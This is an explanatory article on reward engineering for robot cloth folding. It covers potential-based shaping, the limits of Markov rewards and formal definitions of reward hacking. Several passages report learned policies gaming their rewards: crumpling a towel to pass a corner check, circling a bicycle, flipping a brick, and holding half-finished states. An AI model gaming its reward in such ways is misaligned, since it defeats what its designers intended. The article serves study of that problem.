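# Reward engineering in deep reinforcement learning: why a reward for cloth folding is hard to specify

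## Rewards, and what people mean by a folded shirt

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. The program acts, a rule called the reward function calculates the reward for the result, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Reward engineering means writing the reward function so that a program that earns a high reward has also done the job people wanted.

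Laundry is a difficult and current case for reward engineering. Popular Science reported in 2026 that the French startup Gobano Robotics claims an 18-hour towel-folding shift in an industrial laundry, with a 99.5 per cent success rate and 68 per cent of a human worker's throughput. The company starts from human demonstrations and then uses reinforcement learning in a simulator. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a robot that folded unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. But a success rate means little until someone has decided which towels count as folded, and whoever writes a reward function has to decide that before training starts.

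### One robot and one T-shirt

A two-armed robot faces a crumpled T-shirt on a table, with a camera overhead. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including where each part of the shirt lies, the angles of the robot's joints, and whether a gripper is holding the fabric. The observation is the sensor data, here a camera image and the joint angles. It nearly always contains less information than the state, because the camera cannot see the underside of the shirt.

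An action is one command to the motors. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Matas, James and Davison, 2018) describes a cloth-folding experiment in which each action was four numbers, three for the velocity of the gripper and one for how fast it opened or closed. An episode is one attempt, from the crumpled shirt to a finished fold or a time limit. The policy is the learned rule that picks the next action from the current observation. An untrained policy moves erratically, so designers often supply demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done properly. Matas and colleagues used 20 demonstrations.

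At each step the reward function returns a number, and the sum of those numbers over the episode is the return. Most designers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the shirt is folded and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The return is about 0.37 if the robot finishes folding at step 100 and about 0.05 if it finishes at step 300. Without discounting, the return is 1 in both cases, so folding faster does not increase it.

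The value of a state is the average return the current policy gets from that state onward. Amin and colleagues trained a network to estimate something close to this for laundry, the number of steps left until success, on a scale from −1 up to 0 for a finished task. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from that state. If the policy averages a return of 0.30 from a flat shirt, but only 0.20 after the robot pinches the hem and catches just the top layer of fabric, that pinch has an advantage of about −0.10, and training makes it rarer. Values and advantages are both calculated from the reward, so if the reward favors the wrong result, even accurate estimates of them will favor it too.

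### Paying at the end or along the way

A sparse reward is given only when the task is complete. Matas and colleagues used a reward of 100 for success and 0 otherwise. For a new task, a designer has to write only new success conditions, and perhaps search again for good training settings. But an untrained policy almost never folds anything by accident, so nearly every episode returns zero, and the reward provides no basis for favoring one failed attempt over another. Matas and colleagues used the 20 demonstrations to get past this problem.

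A dense reward also changes during the task. For a towel, it might rise at each step as two opposite corners come closer together. Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning, for instance 0.1 each time the robot grasps the hem. The robot might then collect the most reward by grasping and releasing the hem until time runs out, though one mathematical form of shaping prevents it from gaining reward this way.

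The task metric is the measure by which people judge the finished work, such as the share of shirts that a laundry supervisor accepts. It can differ from the reward. Supervisors take longer to judge a shirt than a camera takes to measure it, so designers use a proxy measure, a quantity they can measure in place of the one they care about. Visible area is an obvious candidate because a shirt folded in half covers about half as much table as it did when flat, but a scrunched-up shirt can cover the same area.

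Reward hacking is scoring well on the written reward without doing what its author intended. Matas and colleagues encountered it in one of their tasks, which was to fold a square face towel, about 28 cm on a side, along its diagonal. The natural condition is that two diagonally opposite corners end up close together. After seeing the robot satisfy this by crumpling the cloth, they also required any two corners that share a side to stay more than three quarters of a side length apart, which is 21 cm for this towel. People presumably don't think to specify this at first because they would never call a crumpled towel folded.

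Those corner distances were easy to get because training took place in a simulator. Exact information that a simulator has and a real robot lacks is called privileged state. Matas and colleagues fed it to a second network that scored the policy's actions during training, while the policy used small colour images and the arm's readings. After training, they could discard the second network and run the policy on a real arm.

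### What the instruction leaves unsaid

A first attempt to write "fold this shirt neatly" as conditions that a computer could check might require an outline on the table within 2 cm of a 25 by 30 cm rectangle, both sleeves inside the outline, and no part of the shirt more than 4 cm above the table. These conditions should still hold a second after the grippers let go, since a fold that springs open is no use. Matas and colleagues needed a similar condition for hanging a towel on a hanger. The corners had to stay at least 5 cm off the ground for 20 simulation steps after release, to exclude towels that were sliding off.

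The draft looks strict, but a robot could meet it with a shirt that most people would refold. Anyone who gives the instruction takes a good deal more for granted:

- One side should face up, usually the front. A shirt with its print folded to the inside has the same outline.
- The sleeves should lie flat as well as inside the rectangle. A sleeve bunched up under the top layer passes the outline test and may pass the height test too.
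- There should be no creases, which means that someone has to choose a depth at which a ripple becomes a crease. The right depth varies with the fabric. As Longhini, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfolding the Literature*, explain in their review of robotic cloth manipulation, woven shirts and jeans retain creases, while the knitted fabric of T-shirts resists wrinkles.
- The shirt should come out at a size that stacks. This is a fact about the pile as much as about the shirt, and a child's shirt and an adult's shirt folded along the same relative lines will not match.
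- The robot should not drag the shirt across the table, stretch the collar or tear a seam. Dragging and mild stretching may leave no trace in a photograph of the result, so a reward that looks only at the final state cannot penalise them.

Reasonable people could fill in this list differently, and robotics researchers have done so. For *GarmentTracking* (2023), volunteers folded short-sleeved shirts in half from left to right and then in half from top to bottom. The guide for human demonstrators and evaluators in *UniFolding* (2023) is to fold in both sleeves at once and then fold the garment in half. The procedure in *FoldNet++* (2026) has seven steps: the robot folds the near half of the shirt to the midline, drags the shirt towards itself, folds the far half to the midline, drags the shirt away, folds it across, flips it over and moves it aside.

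The *GarmentTracking* rule has no step for tucking in short sleeves, so a judge who insists on tucked sleeves may well reject a shirt folded exactly by that rule. A judge who forbids dragging has to reject the *FoldNet++* procedure, which includes dragging as a deliberate step. I don't think any of these rules is wrong, and a designer could leave the choice to the customer.

In *SpeedFolding*, a two-armed system from 2022, the user supplies an outline of the garment and a list of folding lines drawn on it. The same work also tries the "2-second" fold, a known shortcut for T-shirts.

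Even when people agree on the fold, someone still has to set the tolerance, and that choice affects the measured success rate. Matas and colleagues ran their diagonal fold 30 times on a real arm. Of those same 30 trials, 53 per cent passed when the two corners could lie up to 15 cm apart, 40 per cent passed at 10 cm, and 20 per cent passed at 5 cm.

### Why cloth resists measurement

Six numbers describe a rigid block's pose, three for position and three for orientation. A reward for placing the block can compare them with six target numbers. Cloth has no single pose like this. Longhini and colleagues point out that it breaks three assumptions common in robotics: that objects are rigid, that their dynamics are known and that a few numbers capture their state.

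*Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) models a cloth 38 cm square as a grid of 64 points, each with three coordinates, and two grippers bring the full state to 198 numbers. Neighbouring points are more than 5 cm apart, so a narrow wrinkle can fall between them and leave the 198 numbers almost unchanged. Gu, Zhou and colleagues note in *A Survey on Robotic Manipulation of Deformable Objects* (2023) that the state of a deformable object has, in principle, infinitely many dimensions. Anyone who chooses a finite grid is therefore also deciding which details to ignore.

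Cloth also hides parts of itself, and a good fold puts most of the fabric out of sight. To estimate how much is hidden, *Robustness without Wrinkles* assumes that each row of the cloth runs straight from one side to the other, and subtracts the visible length from the known length. The assumption is reasonable for a square folded straight across, but it would fail for a sleeve tucked in at an angle. Touch might help where the camera fails, but Gu and colleagues describe tactile information as sparse and local, and a robot gets it only where it touches the cloth.

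Layers are another problem, since a T-shirt has two even when unfolded. *Diffusion Dynamics Models with Generative State Estimation for Cloth Manipulation* (2025) identifies this dual-layer structure as a particular challenge of T-shirts. If a gripper catches only the front of the shirt and pulls it over, the view from above may closely resemble a proper fold, while the back still lies flat underneath. A reward computed from that image would then be high for both the failed fold and a proper one.

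Cloth is also sensitive to small differences in motion. A push that would only move a block also changes the shape of a cloth, by an amount that depends on stiffness, elasticity and friction. On their real arm, Matas and colleagues had a height margin of roughly 1 cm for a successful grasp. Imprecise movements crumpled the fabric, and the robot could not recover. They attributed this partly to the simulator, whose cloth was softer and more tolerant of error than real cloth. Because two nearly identical attempts can earn very different returns, the learner needs many attempts to find out which actions were good. According to the review by Longhini and colleagues, however, elasticity does not directly affect the outcome of flattening and folding, although stiffness and friction still play a part.

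*Disentangling perception and reasoning for improving data efficiency in learning cloth manipulation* (2026) lists cloth's large state space, complex dynamics and self-occlusion as the usual explanations for why cloth policies are hard to develop. The same properties make rewards hard to compute, at least on a real table, where the reward function has to work from the same partial view as the policy. A simulator removes this measurement problem because it has the position of every point, but someone still has to decide which arrangements of those points are neat.

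### What to achieve, and how

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since otherwise it may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Knowledge about method belongs in the initial policy or initial value estimates. The face-towel experiment fits this advice well, since its reward described the finished fold and left the technique to the demonstrations.

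The advice is harder to apply to a shirt than to chess, where the rules define a win. If a customer cares only about the stack, "no dragging" is a matter of method and the robot should be free to drag, but if the customer worries about wear on the fabric, it is part of the result. The designer cannot tell which applies without knowing what the customer wants, and the customer has usually not said.

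Sutton and Barto also qualify the advice. They acknowledge that a learner with a sparse reward may act for long periods without receiving any, and that in practice designers adjust the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable. They also describe experiments in which a learner short of time, information or computing power came closer to its designer's goal when its reward differed from that goal.

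A folding reward has to match what people mean by a folded shirt, which requires more conditions and stricter ones. It also has to be learnable, so an untrained robot must be able to obtain some reward, and stricter conditions make that less likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sparse reward has five conditions, and an untrained robot meets each of them in one episode out of ten, independently of the rest. It will meet all five about once in 100,000 episodes. At a minute per episode, the average wait for the first reward is 69 days. If the designer deletes the condition about creases, the wait falls to about a week, but the robot can then receive the reward for a creased shirt.

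## What the mathematics of reward shaping guarantees

A designer who does not want to delete the crease condition can keep the strict reward and add smaller rewards for partial progress. The robot may then collect the smaller rewards and never finish. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had this problem when they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalize riding away from it. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

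Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without this risk. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper with the same title, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right. A right move then earns 2 and a left move still has a reward of −1, so each trip right and back earns 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that shuttles back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal.

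### Paying for a change in potential

The remedy starts from a potential function Φ, which gives each state a score. On every step the designer adds this shaping term to the original reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with the shaping term if and only if it is optimal without it. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A right move still gives a reward of 2, but a left move now gives −4. Going back and forth therefore gives a total of −2, the same as with no bonus.

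The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same cancellation removes every later state up to sₙ₋₁. Only the two ends survive, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, arrives at

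shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The robot cannot influence Φ(s₀), because someone puts the shirt on the table before the robot acts. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it cannot change how the policies rank. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. That is useful in deep reinforcement learning, where training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

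Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor or adding a constant, any other change can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, though not necessarily in the designer's own. The bonus of 0.1 for grasping the hem does harm because the robot can repeat the grasp. If its gripper could close only once per episode, and the best fold began with that grasp anyway, the same bonus would leave the best policy unchanged. The designer would have to check such conditions for each robot and each garment.

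Designers often don't check whether their shaping changes the optimal policy. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, describes improvised shaping as typically unsafe, meaning that it is likely to change the optimal solution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies, and potential-based shaping is only part of that set. For example, a designer could also subtract reward from an action that is already a mistake, but would have to know that it is a mistake, whereas potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

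### A half-fold worth 0.25

Suppose a designer pays 0.25 at every step on which the shirt is folded in half, and 1 for the completed fold, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99 and the robot has 150 steps left. If it holds the half-fold until time runs out, it collects

0.25 × (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 19.5

If it finishes at once, it collects 1. Researchers have seen a block-stacking robot that would not finish for much the same reason.

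Raising the reward for completion to 20 is not enough to fix this. Waiting one more step earns 0.25 and reduces the value of the completion reward by 1 per cent through discounting. If the completion reward is below 25, the robot does best to hold the half-fold and complete it on the last step.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of reward designs for robot locomotion, distinguishes rewarding the current value of Φ, which it calls direct reward shaping, from rewarding an improvement in Φ. The reward of 0.25 per step is direct shaping. To reward improvement instead, the designer assigns a potential of 0.25 to the half-fold and 0 to both the flat shirt and the completed fold.

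| Step | Reward with 0.25 per step | Reward with a potential of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the flat shirt in half | 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475 |
| Hold the half-fold | 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025 |
| Undo the half-fold | 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Complete the fold | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.75 |

The robot now receives 0.2475 for reaching the half-fold and loses 0.0025 for each step it waits there. From the half-fold, finishing at once is worth 0.75 and finishing one step later is worth 0.74. Without shaping, these values would be 1 and 0.99, so shaping lowers both by 0.25 and does not change the difference between them. If the robot undoes the fold and redoes it, it loses about 0.005, the same as for standing still for two steps.

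Leaving γ out of the shaping term does almost no harm when the half-fold has a potential of 0.25, but with a potential of 2, the robot does better by waiting than by finishing. Finishing from the half-fold then nets 1 − 2 = −1. Holding the half-fold brings zero reward until the time limit, when the robot loses the 2, but discounting has by then reduced that loss to about 0.45. With γ restored, holding until the limit nets −2, so finishing is better again.

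### What the designer still has to supply

The theorem holds for any Φ, so it doesn't help designers choose one. Klassen explains that the ideal choice is to set Φ(s) equal to the best return obtainable from s. The best return in the shaped problem is then zero from every state, and the robot only has to look one step ahead. But anyone who knew the best returns in the original problem would already have solved the task, so designers approximate them.

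Ng and colleagues used potential-based shaping in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Their potential was minus the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the program had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, making five subgoals. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is the estimated number of steps the task needs. If a shirt fold had five stages and took about 100 steps, this potential would be −90 at the start and −10 after the fourth stage. One entry in a 2026 folding competition also used potential-based shaping.

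The robot's computer must also be able to calculate Φ at every step, usually from a camera image when the robot works on a real table. The sum cancels even if the measurements are wrong, as long as the designer uses the same reading for the end of one step and the start of the next. So if a one-layer fold is measured as a half-fold, the error will misdirect the robot for a while, but it will not make the one-layer fold optimal.

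Potential-based shaping does not protect against flaws in the original reward. When Matas and colleagues checked only that two corners of a towel were close together, a crumpled towel passed the check. Adding a potential-based bonus would have left this flaw unchanged and might have helped the robot find it sooner.

Shaping can change which behavior is best when episodes can end in more than one state. Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first gives 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the first gives more whenever γ is above about 0.1. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) causes this, because the robot's actions affect where the episode ends. Grześ therefore requires Φ to be zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if a time limit ends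 it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Without discounting, giving all end states the same potential also works, which is why the goal in Klassen's example could keep its potential of 9.

Forgetting this rule at the time limit would do no harm if the half-fold had a potential of 0.25. If the potential were 10, the robot would learn to hold the half-fold, because holding it for 150 steps would net about −7.8, while finishing at once would net −9.

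The theorem also does not establish how fast the robot learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) analyses this for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state and corrects an entry after every step. The paper compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. When the first learner moves from s to s′, its correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of the reward. The second learner's correction includes the same amount, because its estimate for the next state already contains Φ(s′) and the entry being corrected contains Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts, so their entries for state s always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule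 that picks actions by comparing their estimates will pick them with the same probabilities in both cases.

Shaping of this kind is therefore a way to give the learner initial value estimates, which Sutton and Barto recommend as the place for designers to put their knowledge of how to do a task. A poor potential can therefore slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks with a goal to reach. If the initial estimates are too low, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic environments. His proof covers learners that store values in a table, and he extends it to related methods. He suggested that shaping may have additional benefits when states are continuous, as they are for cloth, but he left that case to later research.

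Designers facing a sparse reward sometimes add intrinsic motivation, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A folding robot might earn this reward by crumpling the shirt in one new way after another. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that such bonuses can change which policies are optimal. Earlier potential-based methods did not apply to many of these bonuses, because the bonus is often a complex function that changes with training.

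### Rules that no Markov reward can express

Shaping takes the original reward as given. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a suitable reward exists at all. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions in an episode). For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

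One of their examples is a grid on which the program may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. Similarly, suppose a laundry has shirts in two sizes and lets its robot start with either sleeve, provided it starts with the same one on both sizes. Starting on the left earns *a* for a small shirt and *b* for a large one, and starting on the right earns *c* and *d*. Over one shirt of each size, the two acceptable policies earn *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *c* + *b*. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

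*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if the designer can list the good actions for each state separately and accept every policy that chooses only listed actions. The sleeve rule fails this condition because whether "left" is good for a large shirt depends on what the robot does with a small one.

Rules about history can fail in a similar way. A ban on dragging is easy to express, since the reward can include a penalty at each step where the robot drags the cloth. But suppose a customer accepts a shirt whose collar the robot has gripped once and rejects one whose collar it has gripped twice, because the fabric stretches. If the state records only the current positions of the cloth and the grippers, the first and second grips look identical and must receive the same reward. To leave one grip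 unpenalized, that reward must equal the reward for leaving the collar alone, so a second grip goes unpenalized too. The designer can solve this by adding a count of collar grips to the state. The policy also needs this count as an input, because otherwise its actions cannot depend on whether the robot has already gripped the collar.

Abel and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor, and they do not consider how a reward affects learning speed. Under these assumptions, they drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

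They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. This helps little with cloth, which has too many possible states. *Robustness without Wrinkles* uses 198 numbers to describe a cloth and two grippers, and if each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁹⁸ states. Another of their theorems may matter more for cloth folding. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Two fabrics that respond differently to the same pull count as two environments.

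For folding, rules that a designer expresses badly are probably a bigger problem than rules that no reward can express, because adding a counter or something similar to the state makes it possible to express many of the latter.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the designer trains on a proxy reward that differs from the true one. They call the two rewards a hackable pair if some policy π′ has a higher expected return than another policy π under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

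Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

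Dropping the crease condition makes a folding reward hackable. Suppose one policy gets 90 out of 100 shirts into the right outline, all of them creased, and another gets 80 into the outline with no creases. Without the crease condition, the first policy earns 90 and the second earns 80. With the condition, the first earns 0 and the second still earns 80.

The main theorem covers policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. If the set of allowed policies includes every small adjustment around some policy, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the allowed policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility. The theorem holds because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, like the height of a tilted plane. When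 two planes tilt in different directions, some step goes up on one and down on the other, and since every small adjustment is allowed, some policy corresponds to that step. Potential-based shaping meets the theorem's condition because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues showed that the result holds even for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For those, they claimed that a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that claim by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that ranks one above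 the other must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it, so a safe proxy has to be constant or equivalent to the true reward.

These results assume a finite environment and Markov rewards, and they rely on a very strict definition of hackability. The definition counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy would be unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and seeks a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired reward is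 unhackable for that pair, a much weaker guarantee but one that a designer can obtain.

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, and if it does, the loss in true return may be small. Skalse and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine how often hacking occurs in practice and how severe it is.

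## Experiments with success-only and staged rewards

The theorems describe the best policy under a given reward, but a robot in training may never find that policy. Researchers can test how much the reward matters in practice by changing only the reward and keeping the robot, the task and the learning algorithm the same. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) did this with Lego bricks at DeepMind in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Their experiment shows that a staged reward is hard to write even for a rigid object that is easy to measure.

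### Four rewards for stacking a brick

The experiments used a simulated Jaco, a commercial robot arm with six joints and three fingers, which had to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The policy set the velocities of all nine joints and received privileged state information, including the position and orientation of both bricks. Each condition had ten policies, trained from different random starting networks.

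Popov and colleagues first trained the robot on each half of the task separately, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot learned both. The first policies that could stack a brick already in the gripper appeared after about 200,000 steps, and the first that could lift a brick off the table after about 300,000. The researchers used an extended version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their returns. They updated the networks 40 times per step. With one update per step, as in the original algorithm, the robot had made no apparent progress on stacking after a million steps. So a robot's failure to learn from a success-only reward may be partly due to the algorithm.

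For the full task they wrote five reward components:

| Component | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Smooth reach | The fingertips get closer to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth carry | The robot holds the first brick and brings it closer to its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |

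The robot earns these rewards at every step it spends in the relevant state. If it stacks the brick after 50 steps, it earns 1 for each of the remaining 100.

With the stacking reward alone, the robot made no progress. When the grasp reward was added, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reach reward made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it learned nothing beyond that. It learned to stack only with the full composite reward, which included the two smooth terms. Learning to stack took fewer than 10 million steps, which Popov and colleagues equate to less than ten hours on 16 robots. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

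Without the smooth terms, the robot stalls at grasping because its reward doesn't increase again until the bricks are stacked. Once it holds the brick in the air, it is back to a success-only problem, and it also stops earning 0.25 per step if it drops the brick. The experiment doesn't show which smooth term made the difference, because the full reward added both at once. It also compared combinations of components, not different amounts for each, so it shows only that 0.125 and 0.25 worked in this one case.

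Popov and colleagues then changed where episodes began. In one version, some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper. All three composite rewards now gave better results, and some policies learned the full task with only the grasp and stack rewards, but the robot still learned nothing from the success-only reward. In another version, a previously trained controller acted for a random number of steps before the learner took over, sometimes with the brick almost in place. With these starts, every policy learned to stack from the success-only reward within a million steps, not counting the work of training the controller. On a real robot, a human demonstrator could replace the controller.

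### Three mistakes in the brick reward

While they were designing the components, Popov and colleagues came across three failures.

In one experiment, the reach and grasp rewards led the robot to grip the brick in a way that prevented stacking. The grasp reward depended only on the brick's height, so every grip that lifted the brick earned the same amount. A grasp reward for a shirt would have the same flaw if it gave as much for pinching one layer as for pinching both.

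In another, the robot held the brick and would not stack it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose that 60 steps remain and that lowering and releasing the brick takes 8 steps with no reward. Holding the brick earns 60 × 0.25 = 15, and stacking it earns 52, so the best policy is to stack. But a robot that has never managed to stack has never received that 52. Each failed attempt reduces its total reward by at least 2, so it learns to keep holding the brick. In the previous section, by contrast, holding the half-fold was the best policy under the reward.

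The third failure was a measurement error. The grasp reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the robot flipped the brick over to earn the reward. Presumably the flip raised that point without lifting the whole brick. Designers of cloth rewards routinely choose reference points, usually corners, and a robot can lift a corner while most of the towel stays on the table.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, avoided the grasping problem by training a real arm that already held its Lego block. Their reward included a term that grew steeply as the block neared its final position and another for pushing down, because the studs resist insertion. The arm first inserted the block after half an hour and succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials after two hours. They also trained a policy, without the steep term, to avoid an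 obstacle and move towards the target. In ten trials, it brought the block close but never inserted it. The equivalent failure in folding a shirt would be to bring the sleeve near the midline and stop there.

### Letting the highest stage set the reward

Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, gave staged rewards a more systematic form. Their robot had to stack a red object on a blue one in a basket that also held a green one, and many of the objects had slanted or rounded sides. They divided the task into five stages, each with its own score between 0 and 1. The highest stage with a score above 0.1 is the active one, and it alone sets the reward:

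reward = (number of stages below the active one + score of the active stage) / 5

| Active stage | What its score measures | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | How close the gripper is to the red object and, once very close, whether it has closed | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lift | How far the red object has risen between 5.5 and 10 cm, with the gripper closed | 0.22 to 0.4 |
| Hover | How close the red object is to a point 4 cm above the blue one | 0.42 to 0.6 |
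| Stack | Whether the red object is within 3 cm of that point sideways and 1 cm vertically | 0.8 |
| Leave | How far the gripper has moved away from the stacked objects | 0.82 to 1 |

Moving up a stage always raises the reward, because a score just above 0.1 in one stage gives more reward than a perfect score in the stage below. The rule also removes the gap that stopped the Lego robot from stacking. The hovering target is the same point that the stacking stage checks, so the robot keeps earning the hovering reward while it lowers the object into place. When it opens the gripper, it keeps the 0.8, and it earns more by moving away. After finishing the stack, the robot keeps earning close to 1 per step until the 20 seconds are up, so it gains nothing by waiting at an earlier stage. It could gain by waiting if finishing ended the episode.

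In the published formulas, the hovering score depends only on the positions of the two objects, and it passes 0.1 when the red object is within about 17 cm of its target. Two objects lying 10 cm apart on the floor of the basket therefore score about 0.32 for hovering, which makes the reward 0.46 before the robot has touched anything. Reaching for the red object and closing the gripper then add nothing to the reward until the object moves. The robot learned anyway, but the same flaw could do more harm with cloth. If the hovering stage of a towel fold checked only the distance between two corners, a crumpled towel could earn that stage's reward before the robot had completed the earlier stages.

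In simulation, with privileged state, the policies trained on this reward stacked five test combinations of objects in 79.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 46.6 per cent for four people who controlled the simulated arm with game pads. The study's main comparisons concern imitation and transfer to real robots, so the 79.3 per cent doesn't show how much the staging rule contributed.

Lee, Devin and colleagues used the staged reward only for this first phase. They then trained a policy that worked from camera images to imitate the simulated experts, ran a policy of this kind on real robots and recorded 85,213 episodes, of which about 69 per cent succeeded. From these recordings they trained a new policy with a reward of 1 at each step where the objects were stacked and 0 otherwise. The new policy succeeded in 81.6 per cent of real attempts, up from 69.6 per cent for the policy that had collected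 the data. When they used 67,446 episodes from a hand-written control program instead, the same method and reward produced a policy that succeeded in 43.4 per cent of attempts, below the program's own 51.2 per cent. A success-only reward was enough to improve a policy that already succeeded most of the time, but the result depended heavily on which controller had produced the recorded attempts.

### Paying only for the finished towel

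Matas and colleagues used a success-only reward, and plain DDPG did not succeed at any of their three tasks. They added the 20 demonstrations and a series of improvements to the algorithm, then retrained it on the diagonal fold with one improvement removed at a time.

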